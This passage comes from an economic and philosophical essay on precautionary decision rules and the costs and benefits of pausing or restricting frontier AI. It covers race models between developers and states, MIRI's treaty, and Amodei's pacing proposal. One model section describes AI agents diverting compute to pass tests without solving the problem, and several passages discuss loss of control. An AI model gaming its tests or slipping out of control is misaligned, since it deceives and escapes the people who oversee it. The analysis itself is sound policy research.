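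To prevent this, defenders of the rules exclude far-fetched dangers. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster says that scholars of precaution all seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precaution. The requirement is sensible, but it brings probability back in a cruder form, because a danger judged barely realistic can decide the whole matter while one judged slightly less likely is ignored.

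### When maximin is reasonable

Even without such disputes, maximin can be absurdly cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin leads to the first, even if the 15 is 99% likely. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who defends the rule, therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls:

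- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

Extinction is unacceptable, and the estimates of its probability are poor. How much people would care about the gains depends on what AI offers. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, extra consumption is worth little to the average American but longer lives are worth a great deal, and growth matters far more to people who are poor today. Gardiner's conditions therefore give some support to banning an AI that would only make rich countries richer, but hardly any to banning one that would cure most diseases. The ban must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, which it doesn't if AI is needed to prevent some other disaster.

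Greg Bognar argues that Gardiner's rule is unnecessary, because a government could treat every outcome as equally likely and maximise expected value. The payoffs above support his argument. With even odds between safe and unsafe, the ban comes first at 0, ahead of staging at −60. With all three cases equally likely, staging comes first at −73. But this method depends on the list of cases as much as maximin does. If the government divided "safe" into four cases, the chance of "unsafe" would drop to 20% and staging would beat the ban. *There is no core to precaution* objects instead that no single rule can capture what careful people do. It compares precaution to navigation, where several practices together keep a ship safe.

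### A precaution that may not work

In the tables, the ban always prevents the harm that AI would do, but in Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake, the precaution may fail. Adding iron acetate may save the lake, may be unnecessary, or may fail to stop the lake from dying. The chemical also harms animals that drink the water, which counts as a loss of 5, compared with a loss of 12 if the lake dies.

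The worst result of treating the lake is a loss of 17, because the lake dies and the animals suffer too. The worst result of leaving it alone is a loss of 12, so maximin favors leaving it alone. Minimax regret favors treatment, because the regret is only 5 if the treatment was unnecessary, but 7 if leaving the lake alone missed a chance to save it.

A costly AI restriction is similar if catastrophe might happen despite it. The worst outcome is then to have both the cost of the restriction and the catastrophe, so maximin counts against restricting AI at all. Hansson accepts that result for the lake and regards leaving it alone as the cautious choice. Most advocates of AI restrictions would not accept it for AI, which suggests that they have something closer to minimax regret in mind.

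### The safe minimum standard

Conservation economists developed a rule that considers cost without weighing it against an expected benefit. In the 1950s Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed keeping a species or habitat above the point where it could no longer recover. Richard Bishop later gave this "safe minimum standard" its usual form: society should avoid the irreversible loss unless the cost of doing so is unacceptably large.

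American law on endangered species works in roughly this way. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect the snail darter, a small fish. Congress then set up a committee that could exempt projects from the law. The committee refused to exempt the dam, but Congress exempted it in 1979, so the decision about what cost was unacceptable was ultimately political.

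The standard would make restricting AI the default and require opponents of a restriction to show that its cost was intolerable. The $600 billion delay would cost 2% of one year's GDP, half of what the United States lost in the pandemic. Many people would find that tolerable, so they would support the delay even if it cut the risk of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points. To pass a cost-benefit test, the delay would have to cut the risk by 0.018 points. People would probably reject a permanent ban that gave up cures for most diseases, because they would find that loss intolerable.

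The standard is easier to apply than a cost-benefit test because nobody has to assign a monetary value to extinction. But if a government applied it to one danger at a time, the total cost could become intolerable, as it could with separate cost-benefit tests. The standard also does not distinguish a restriction that removes most of the danger from one that removes hardly any.

### Fixed ceilings on risk

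Engineers and safety regulators often set a limit on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, below that limit. The AI specialists' estimate of 3% averages about 1 in 2,600 a year, nearly four times the limit.

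A ceiling gives developers a clear target, but its main fault is that it stays fixed however large the promised benefits, which is also one of its strengths. The average person's chance of dying is nearly 0.8% a year, about eighty times the ceiling. An AI system that halved this chance but carried a 0.02% yearly risk of extinction would make almost everyone alive safer, yet the ceiling would forbid it. People might accept that result out of concern for future generations, but they would need to defend it on those grounds.

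A ceiling on risk has to apply to the total, as does a threshold for ignoring small probabilities. A hundred AI projects that each had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction would together have about a 9.5% chance of causing it.

Martin Peterson has proposed a stricter rule that eliminates any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below a fixed level, and leaves another rule to choose among the rest. If the level is −500, the rule eliminates only proceeding in the first table and everything except staging in the second. If the level is −150, it eliminates every option in the second table, so the rule needs a provision for cases in which every option is dangerous.

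### Maxipok

Under Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, people who want to do the most good for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Unlike maximin, maxipok uses probabilities, but it gives no weight to how good an OK outcome is.

Maxipok's choice of policy can depend on which losses count as existential. Suppose the chance of "unsafe" is 5% and the chance of the other disaster is 1%. If only a loss of 1,000 counts, the chance of an acceptable outcome is 100% with staging, 99% with the ban and 95% with proceeding. If a loss of 200 also counts, staging falls to 95% while the ban stays at 99%, so maxipok favors the ban. But a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe if humanity could reach most of its potential only with advanced AI, since such a catastrophe need not involve extinction. Maxipok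 would then support a long pause instead.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that maxipok can recommend harmful actions. Suppose that terrorists with biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5% less valuable for ever. To compare the two effects, let $P$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript $b$ marks the baseline and $x$ the action. The gain from the action is

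$$\Delta EV = (P_x-P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

If a good future is worth 100, the lower risk under the world government is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1, but the worse future means a loss of 5. Someone following maxipok would accept this net loss. The same could be true of an AI ban that governments could enforce only through permanent surveillance of everyone. If the ban removed a 5% risk but made the future 20% worse, the gain would be 5 and the loss 20.

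Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, so that only survival mattered. This might be true if any decent civilisation eventually became an ideal society. But *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a permanent dictator could leave the world almost anywhere between terrible and excellent, and might not care what was right. A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the argument, objects that Bostrom himself called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. That is fair to Bostrom, but the rule is least reliable for restrictions that would change how people are governed, as a worldwide AI ban probably would.

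### The innovation principle

Since 2013 a group of European companies has promoted an "innovation principle" alongside precaution, under which the European Union would assess and address how any new rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto notes that some critics see it as a way for corporate lobbyists to neutralise precaution. On a modest reading, though, it only requires regulators to count all the drawbacks of a restriction, as any decent cost-benefit analysis does.

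The Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) argues that regulators who follow almost any precautionary principle treat innovation as "guilty until proven innocent" and lose the benefits of trial and error. Adam Thierer, a writer on technology policy, argues that governments should permit new technologies by default and deal with any problems later. This approach works for many uses of AI, as it does in Gans's model of reversible adoption, but it fails for irreversible harm because it may be impossible to fix the problem later.

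Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of precaution and innovation are compatible, since both require regulators to count the cost of two possible mistakes. They can ban a harmless system or approve a harmful one. Kaivanto borrows a model from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. The regulator sees a test result and should ban the system if a harmful system is at least $\ell^{*}$ times as likely as a harmless one to produce that result, where

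$$\ell^{*}=\frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{harmful})}\times\frac{\text{cost of a mistaken ban}}{\text{cost of a mistaken approval}}$$

For a choice between proceeding and a ban, the payoffs in the first table give a threshold of 19 × 0.1, or 1.9. Suppose the test scores follow bell curves and harmful systems score one standard deviation worse on average. The regulator would then ban 44% of harmful systems and 13% of harmless ones, and the test would raise the expected value from 45 to 55.

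Sometimes one mistake is so much worse than the other that the test result should not change the decision. Suppose the regulator skips the test if even a harmless system would fail it 99% of the time. If the chance of harm is 5% and a mistaken ban costs 100, the regulator should ban the system without testing it when a mistaken approval would cost more than the amounts below.

| Chance that a harmful system scores worse than a harmless one | Loss above which to ban without testing |
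|---|---|
| 50% (the test is worthless) | 1,900 |
| 64% | 6,900 |
| 76% | 32,000 |

The Rio Declaration's advice not to wait for scientific certainty therefore applies most strongly where the science is weakest. But weak science can also justify immediate approval. If the test is worthless and the loss is 1,000, the regulator should let developers proceed. Kaivanto adds that if people stop trusting scientists, they will treat every test as worthless and split into two camps, one wanting a ban and the other no restriction, depending on which mistake they think is worse.

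Between the two extremes, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring, for instance in a supervised trial that is too small and too short for either mistake to have serious consequences. Such trials suit particular products, such as AI medical devices, much better than general-purpose models, because people can use the latter for almost anything and copy them across borders.

### When the government can pause and learn

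Kaivanto's model is a form of cost-benefit analysis, because the regulator minimises expected cost. Maximin and minimax regret can also agree with a cost-benefit test if the government can pause and learn. Suppose researchers can find out during a short pause whether AI is safe, and the delay costs 10. The pause yields 90 if AI is safe and 0 if it is not. Its expected value is 85.5, compared with 66 for staging. Its worst outcome is no worse than the ban's, and its greatest regret is only 10. All three rules favour the pause, leaving aside the other disaster.

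They part company if the research might miss a real danger. Suppose that researchers detect an unsafe system with probability $d$ and the government lets developers proceed when they find nothing. The pause is then worth

$$85.5-50(1-d)$$

which beats staging if $d$ is above 61%. Maximin and minimax regret both lead back to the ban if there is any chance of a miss, even one in a million, because a miss would cost 1,000. A government that followed either rule strictly could never lift the restriction, since no research is perfect, and would lose the option value that made the pause attractive.

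Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible", the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unlike anything else. If permanence matters because it removes future choices, a cost-benefit test that includes option value already covers it. If humanity's survival is a good that no quantity of other goods could replace, no such test can capture its full importance, and a government may reasonably refuse to trade it for cheaper goods or faster growth. But if restricting AI and not restricting it both put survival at risk, the government still needs to know which risk is larger.

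## What a restriction achieves when developers and states compete

A restriction on one company removes little risk if a rival launches a similar system a few months later. An analyst estimating the benefit of a restriction therefore has to predict what other developers and countries will do.

### Private gains and shared losses

Suppose a new AI system would earn its developer $1 trillion but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the developer has 5,000 employees and a life is worth $10 million, the expected loss of their lives is $500 million, a tiny fraction of the gain. The expected loss for all Americans is $34 trillion. A developer that counted only its own profits and staff would launch the system, even though the launch fails a cost-benefit test by a wide margin. Economists call a loss that falls on other people an external cost.

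Even a developer that counts the whole loss gives up profit without making anyone safer if it holds back and a rival launches instead. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the Asilomar conference of 1975, which helped keep DNA research from advancing faster than knowledge of its dangers, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI developers are closer to Boeing, because they compete for customers and investors as well as for scientific credit.

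### Misaligned AI and market prices

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks how far markets could limit the danger by themselves. In the model, firms hand computing capacity $A$ to an AI agent. The agent diverts an amount $b$ to something its owner never wanted, such as passing a test without solving the problem, and uses the rest for productive work. It chooses $b$ to maximise

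$$m(X)\,\Pi(A-b)+f(b)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the firm's profit, $f(b)$ is the agent's reward from the diverted capacity, and $X$ is total diversion across all firms. Diversion can cause a disaster that hits every firm, with probability $q=1-e^{-\xi X}$, where $\xi$ measures how dangerous diversion is. The share of profit that firms can expect to keep, $m(X)$, falls as this probability rises.

Price changes partly limit how much capacity agents divert. When agents divert a lot, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining productive work more profitable. But a likely disaster reduces the value of profits without reducing the agents' test scores, which encourages more diversion. The same economy can therefore settle at very different levels of diversion. In one of Pinter's examples, agents divert either 3% or 87% of capacity. By the formula, the chance of a disaster that destroys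 99% of output is about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second.

When there is only one sector, firms usually install too much AI capacity because each ignores the danger it adds for the others. In one example, they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best. A small cut by all firms together would then make people better off.

With two sectors, more AI capacity can make people better off. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes consumer devices that need it. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce, and its price rises. Productive work then pays better in the software sector, so agents there divert less. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61% of capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. Adding capacity where diversion is low reduces total diversion, so limiting AI in that sector would do harm. The effect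 disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other.

These results apply to disasters that leave survivors and a working economy. Pinter also asked leading language models for plausible inputs, and their central answers implied little diversion for now. That is weak evidence because nobody has measured these quantities.

### Why two rivals may launch too early

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025, models two rivals who can each launch a powerful AI at a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$, which rises with time spent on safety research, the system is safe and worth $V$. The rival who launches gets a share $1-S$ of that value and the other gets $S$. If the system is not safe, both suffer a loss $D$. The payoffs from leading and following are

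$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I \qquad F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected loss from catastrophe, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same in both, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Each rival prefers to launch first once $V$ exceeds

$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

A planner who adds the two payoffs together launches only when $V$ exceeds

$$V_{\text{social}}=\frac{I+2(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Suppose that launching costs 1, the winner takes everything, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe.

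| Who decides | Value needed to launch if the loss is 100 each | If the loss is 200 each |
|---|---|---|
| A rival who fears being beaten | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A developer with no rival | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| The planner | 23.3 | 45.6 |

If the system is worth 10 and the loss is 100, the leader expects to lose 2 and the follower expects to lose 10. Each would rather lead, although launching makes both worse off than if nobody launched. Tan calls the range between 1.1 and 12.2 the "suicide region". It grows as the catastrophe gets worse. (Tan's printed condition for the region is too strict. If the winner takes everything, the region exists for any loss above zero.)

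A rival that thinks its system is safer has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its chance of success at 90% and its competitor's at 80%, launching first avoids an expected loss of 10, so it should launch even if its system is worth nothing. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A smaller disaster that alerted everyone to the danger would not slow such rivals down, and might speed them up.

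Tan suggests two remedies. The first is for a regulator to make the leader post a bond that it forfeits if it launches without a safety certificate. The private penalty would have to be twice the loss $D$ to bring the leader's threshold up to the planner's. Tan accepts that this is impossible for a global catastrophe, but smaller bonds would still help. The second is for the rivals to agree to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of it.

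The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one rival waits, the other will launch at once. If both were confident that neither would launch, waiting would be worth 0 and launching −2, so neither would want to break the truce. Inside the suicide region, then, the rivals need trustworthy information about each other more than different payoffs, although Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Above 12.2, either rival would gain by breaking the truce, so the agreement would also need penalties or a shared prize. Tan also warns that monitoring could set off a final sprint if it showed that a rival was about to succeed.

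### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses and wins faces no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth $1-W$, and a loss of control costs both states $C$.

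Let $P$ be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, $s$ the chance that a racing winner keeps control, and $\sigma$ the uncertainty about the technology. Racing gives a speed advantage of $B=(1-s)/\sigma$. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

$$C\ge\frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-P)-1$$

It should pause even while its rival races if

$$C\ge\frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P)-1$$

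The table gives these thresholds for evenly matched states. Except where stated, the winner takes everything and $\sigma$ is 0.1.

| Case | $C$ needed to pause if the rival pauses | $C$ needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Losing safely is worth 30% as much as winning | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice as much uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

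In the main case, both states race if $C$ is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. If winning were worth a permanent doubling of US output, or about $1,000 trillion at a 3% discount rate, the loss of all American lives at $10 million each would give a $C$ of 3.4. The United States would then keep to a moratorium if it trusted the other state to do the same, but it would not pause alone.

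An unequal race is harder to stop. If one state has a 95% chance of winning, it should pause regardless of what the other does. The state that is behind should keep racing unless $C$ is at least 3.9, because cutting corners is its only real chance to catch up.

The "moratorium" in this model is less demanding than the name suggests, because one of the pausing states still builds superintelligence and wins. If the agreement barred every state from building it, a state that broke the agreement would be certain to win, with an expected payoff of $0.85-0.15C$. If a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state, the value of $C$ above which states keep the agreement rises from 1.6 to 2.3. The model also leaves out the benefits people lose during the delay.

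Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and the new AI safety institutes. More recent events suggest otherwise. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, President Trump said only China was happy about it, and China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering", according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. China's refusal is hard to interpret because Amodei's proposal also included tighter controls on chip exports to China.

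### How a restriction can fail

Development may simply move elsewhere. If other developers replace a share $\ell$ of the risk that a restriction removes at home, the restriction has to remove

$$\frac{\Delta p^{*}}{1-\ell}$$

at home to break even, where $\Delta p^{*}$ is the break-even risk reduction without such leakage. For the one-year delay that costs $600 billion, the required cut rises from 0.018 to 0.09 percentage points if 80% of the risk moves abroad.

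The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, estimates in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause. At Kearsley's value for a year of life, postponing a 1% extinction risk by six months is worth about $3,000 per American, more than the delay's cost of about $1,800. But if the Chinese company's system were even 0.013 percentage points more likely to cause extinction than the US one, the added risk would cancel the net benefit.

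A restriction may also end with the sudden jump in capabilities that Bostrom warns about. Suppose a rule limits the size of training runs for three years, while each year the supply of chips doubles and better methods make each chip three times as useful. When the rule ends, developers can train with 216 times as much effective computing power as when it began. They might then pass through several dangerous stages before anyone could study them. A rule that also limits chips and research reduces the jump, but intrudes much further into ordinary science and business.

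Enforcing a restriction can create a danger by concentrating power. A body that can inspect every data centre and decide who may train a model would be useful to a government that wanted to silence its opponents. MIRI concedes that its treaty creates some openings for authoritarian rule, although it thinks the present course is worse. If that authoritarian rule became permanent, the restriction would itself have caused irreversible harm.

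A restriction that nobody can lift costs far more than a temporary one. In the earlier example, where an AI brings a constant yearly benefit worth 100 in total, a three-year pause cost 8.5. If the pause has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, its expected cost is 17.7, and the risk reduction needed to justify it doubles. A permanent ban may offset some of that extra cost by removing the danger for longer. A pause could become permanent, since governments have kept bans on human cloning for decades without planning an end to them.

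Bostrom also fears that an early pause could discredit later ones. One participant in the forum discussion *AI pause can be the best course of action* thinks that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could discredit later ones if the next few models turned out to be harmless. *ai pause the case for asap* predicts the opposite, that one successful pause would make another more likely, and adds that governments cannot stop development at a moment's notice. Neither side has much evidence. A pause with a stated purpose and an end date should be harder to discredit, because people could judge it by what researchers learned instead of by whether a disaster happened.

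### Could a pause end the investment?

The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a short pause could become a very long one even if no law extends it. On this view, AI advances because chips improve and investors keep spending more. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so a pause would probably scare investors away and bring an "AI winter", a long period of little funding, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. The writer thinks it would be worse never to build superintelligence than to accept a moderate existential risk.

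Investors have a lot to lose from a slowdown. NDTV cites estimates that AI spending accounts for about half of US economic growth, and reports that S&P 500 companies have gained nearly $33 trillion in value since late 2022, most of it in companies that depend on AI. But in *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the asset manager Invesco expected the September calls for a slowdown to cause only a brief disturbance. It argued that existing models are already useful enough to keep adoption and demand for computing power growing.

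A cost-benefit test can count an AI winter as a delay. If a one-year pause led to a ten-year delay that cost $600 billion a year, the pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.18 percentage points to break even. If it wiped out the whole $33 trillion in market value, and all of that counted as a loss to society, the required cut would be about 1 point. That would overestimate the loss, because part of a company's market value is profit it expects to take from competitors. A winter might also leave less money for safety research, so ten years of it would not produce ten times as much progress as one well-funded year.

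wolajacy's argument is much stronger against a pause that never ends. If superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives, as Bostrom assumes, the loss of it could outweigh a substantial risk of extinction for people now alive. The argument then depends on whether investors would really stay away for good from a technology that had already proved profitable, which seems unlikely.

### Three proposals from 2025 and 2026

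The table applies the break-even test to three proposals that differ mainly in the length of the delay. The middle columns assume that each year of delay costs the United States 2% of GDP and count only American lives. The last column assumes that a safe superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death in the world during the delay. A realistic figure probably lies between the two.

| Proposal | Lost US output | Cut in extinction risk needed to repay it | Cut needed to match all deaths during the delay |
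|---|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | $100 to $150 billion | 0.003 to 0.004 points | 0.12 to 0.19 points |
| A joint US-China pause, for each year | $600 billion | 0.018 points | 0.8 points |
| A treaty that lasts 20 years | $12 trillion | 0.35 points | 15 points |

Amodei (2026) proposes the shortest delay, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The table probably overstates the loss from one wait, since people and older models could continue the research,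 but the loss would recur with every new generation.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. This is evidence that developers can use extra time, but not that the chance of extinction fell by 0.004 points. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which supports Amodei's concern about speed but doesn't show how much risk a wait would remove. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he gives no figure.

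Lesser harms alone would hardly justify the wait. Amodei also warned that misaligned AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. If the damage were $300 billion, a wait that cost $150 billion would have to reduce the probability of that damage by 50 percentage points to break even. The case for the wait therefore depends on much larger losses or a much lower cost.

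The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes that the United States and China pause together. A joint pause avoids the main weakness of a pause by one country, because neither state gives the other the lead. It could also be worth the cost to China. If China lost $400 billion a year and valued each of 1.4 billion lives at $2 million, the pause would have to cut the risk of their deaths by about 0.014 percentage points a year to break even, close to the American figure. MIRI thinks that without enforcement elsewhere, the next-closest developer would catch up in a couple of years, which limits how long such a pause could be useful. The race models give some reason to think that both states could gain from a joint pause, but they provide no evidence that either would trust the other.

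MIRI's proposed treaty would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. It would forbid training runs above $10^{24}$ computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model used, and require approval for smaller runs above $10^{22}$. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that might lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI and benefiting from it.

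MIRI calls even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and notes that industries such as nuclear power guard against far smaller risks. If lost output were the only cost, a treaty that removed such a risk would easily pass a cost-benefit test, even if it lasted 20 years. But if superintelligence would have ended all deaths, and only people now alive count, removing a 10% risk would justify a delay of at most about 13 years. A longer delay would be justified if future generations also count, or if the risk is far above 10%, as MIRI believes.

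The treaty's benefit depends on researchers solving the safety problem during the halt and on inspectors being able to detect secret projects, and nobody has shown that either would happen. Inspection is plausible as long as training requires thousands of specialised chips. MIRI warns that better methods could make the treaty less effective, and says governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

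### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics say that leading AI companies want restrictions because the rules would protect them from competitors. Economists use the term regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), says that Amodei's plan would let the incumbents write the rules and shut others out, and that it does nothing to control the officials who would have the power to stop AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's Global Times called the September proposal an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

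Others doubt that Anthropic wants a slowdown at all. When the company suggested one in June 2026, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of a share sale, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence to set an example of safety, encourages its rivals to race too.

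Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says the company has long supported regulation despite such accusations. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* acknowledges that any market leader would like its competitors to stop, but says Anthropic's leaders "seem sincere" because they have worried for years about losing control of AI. The six-week training delay also makes the proposal harder to dismiss as mere talk, although the delay is short and Anthropic can end it at any time.

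A company's motives do not change how much risk a restriction removes, but regulatory capture can. Incumbents might obtain exemptions for their own most dangerous work or keep out a competitor with safer methods. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, their higher profits would be a transfer from other people and not a loss, but the output and innovation lost through reduced competition would count as losses. A rule's effect on competition also depends on its design. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs that weigh most heavily on small firms. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier mostly holds back whoever is ahead, so it should help competitors catch up.
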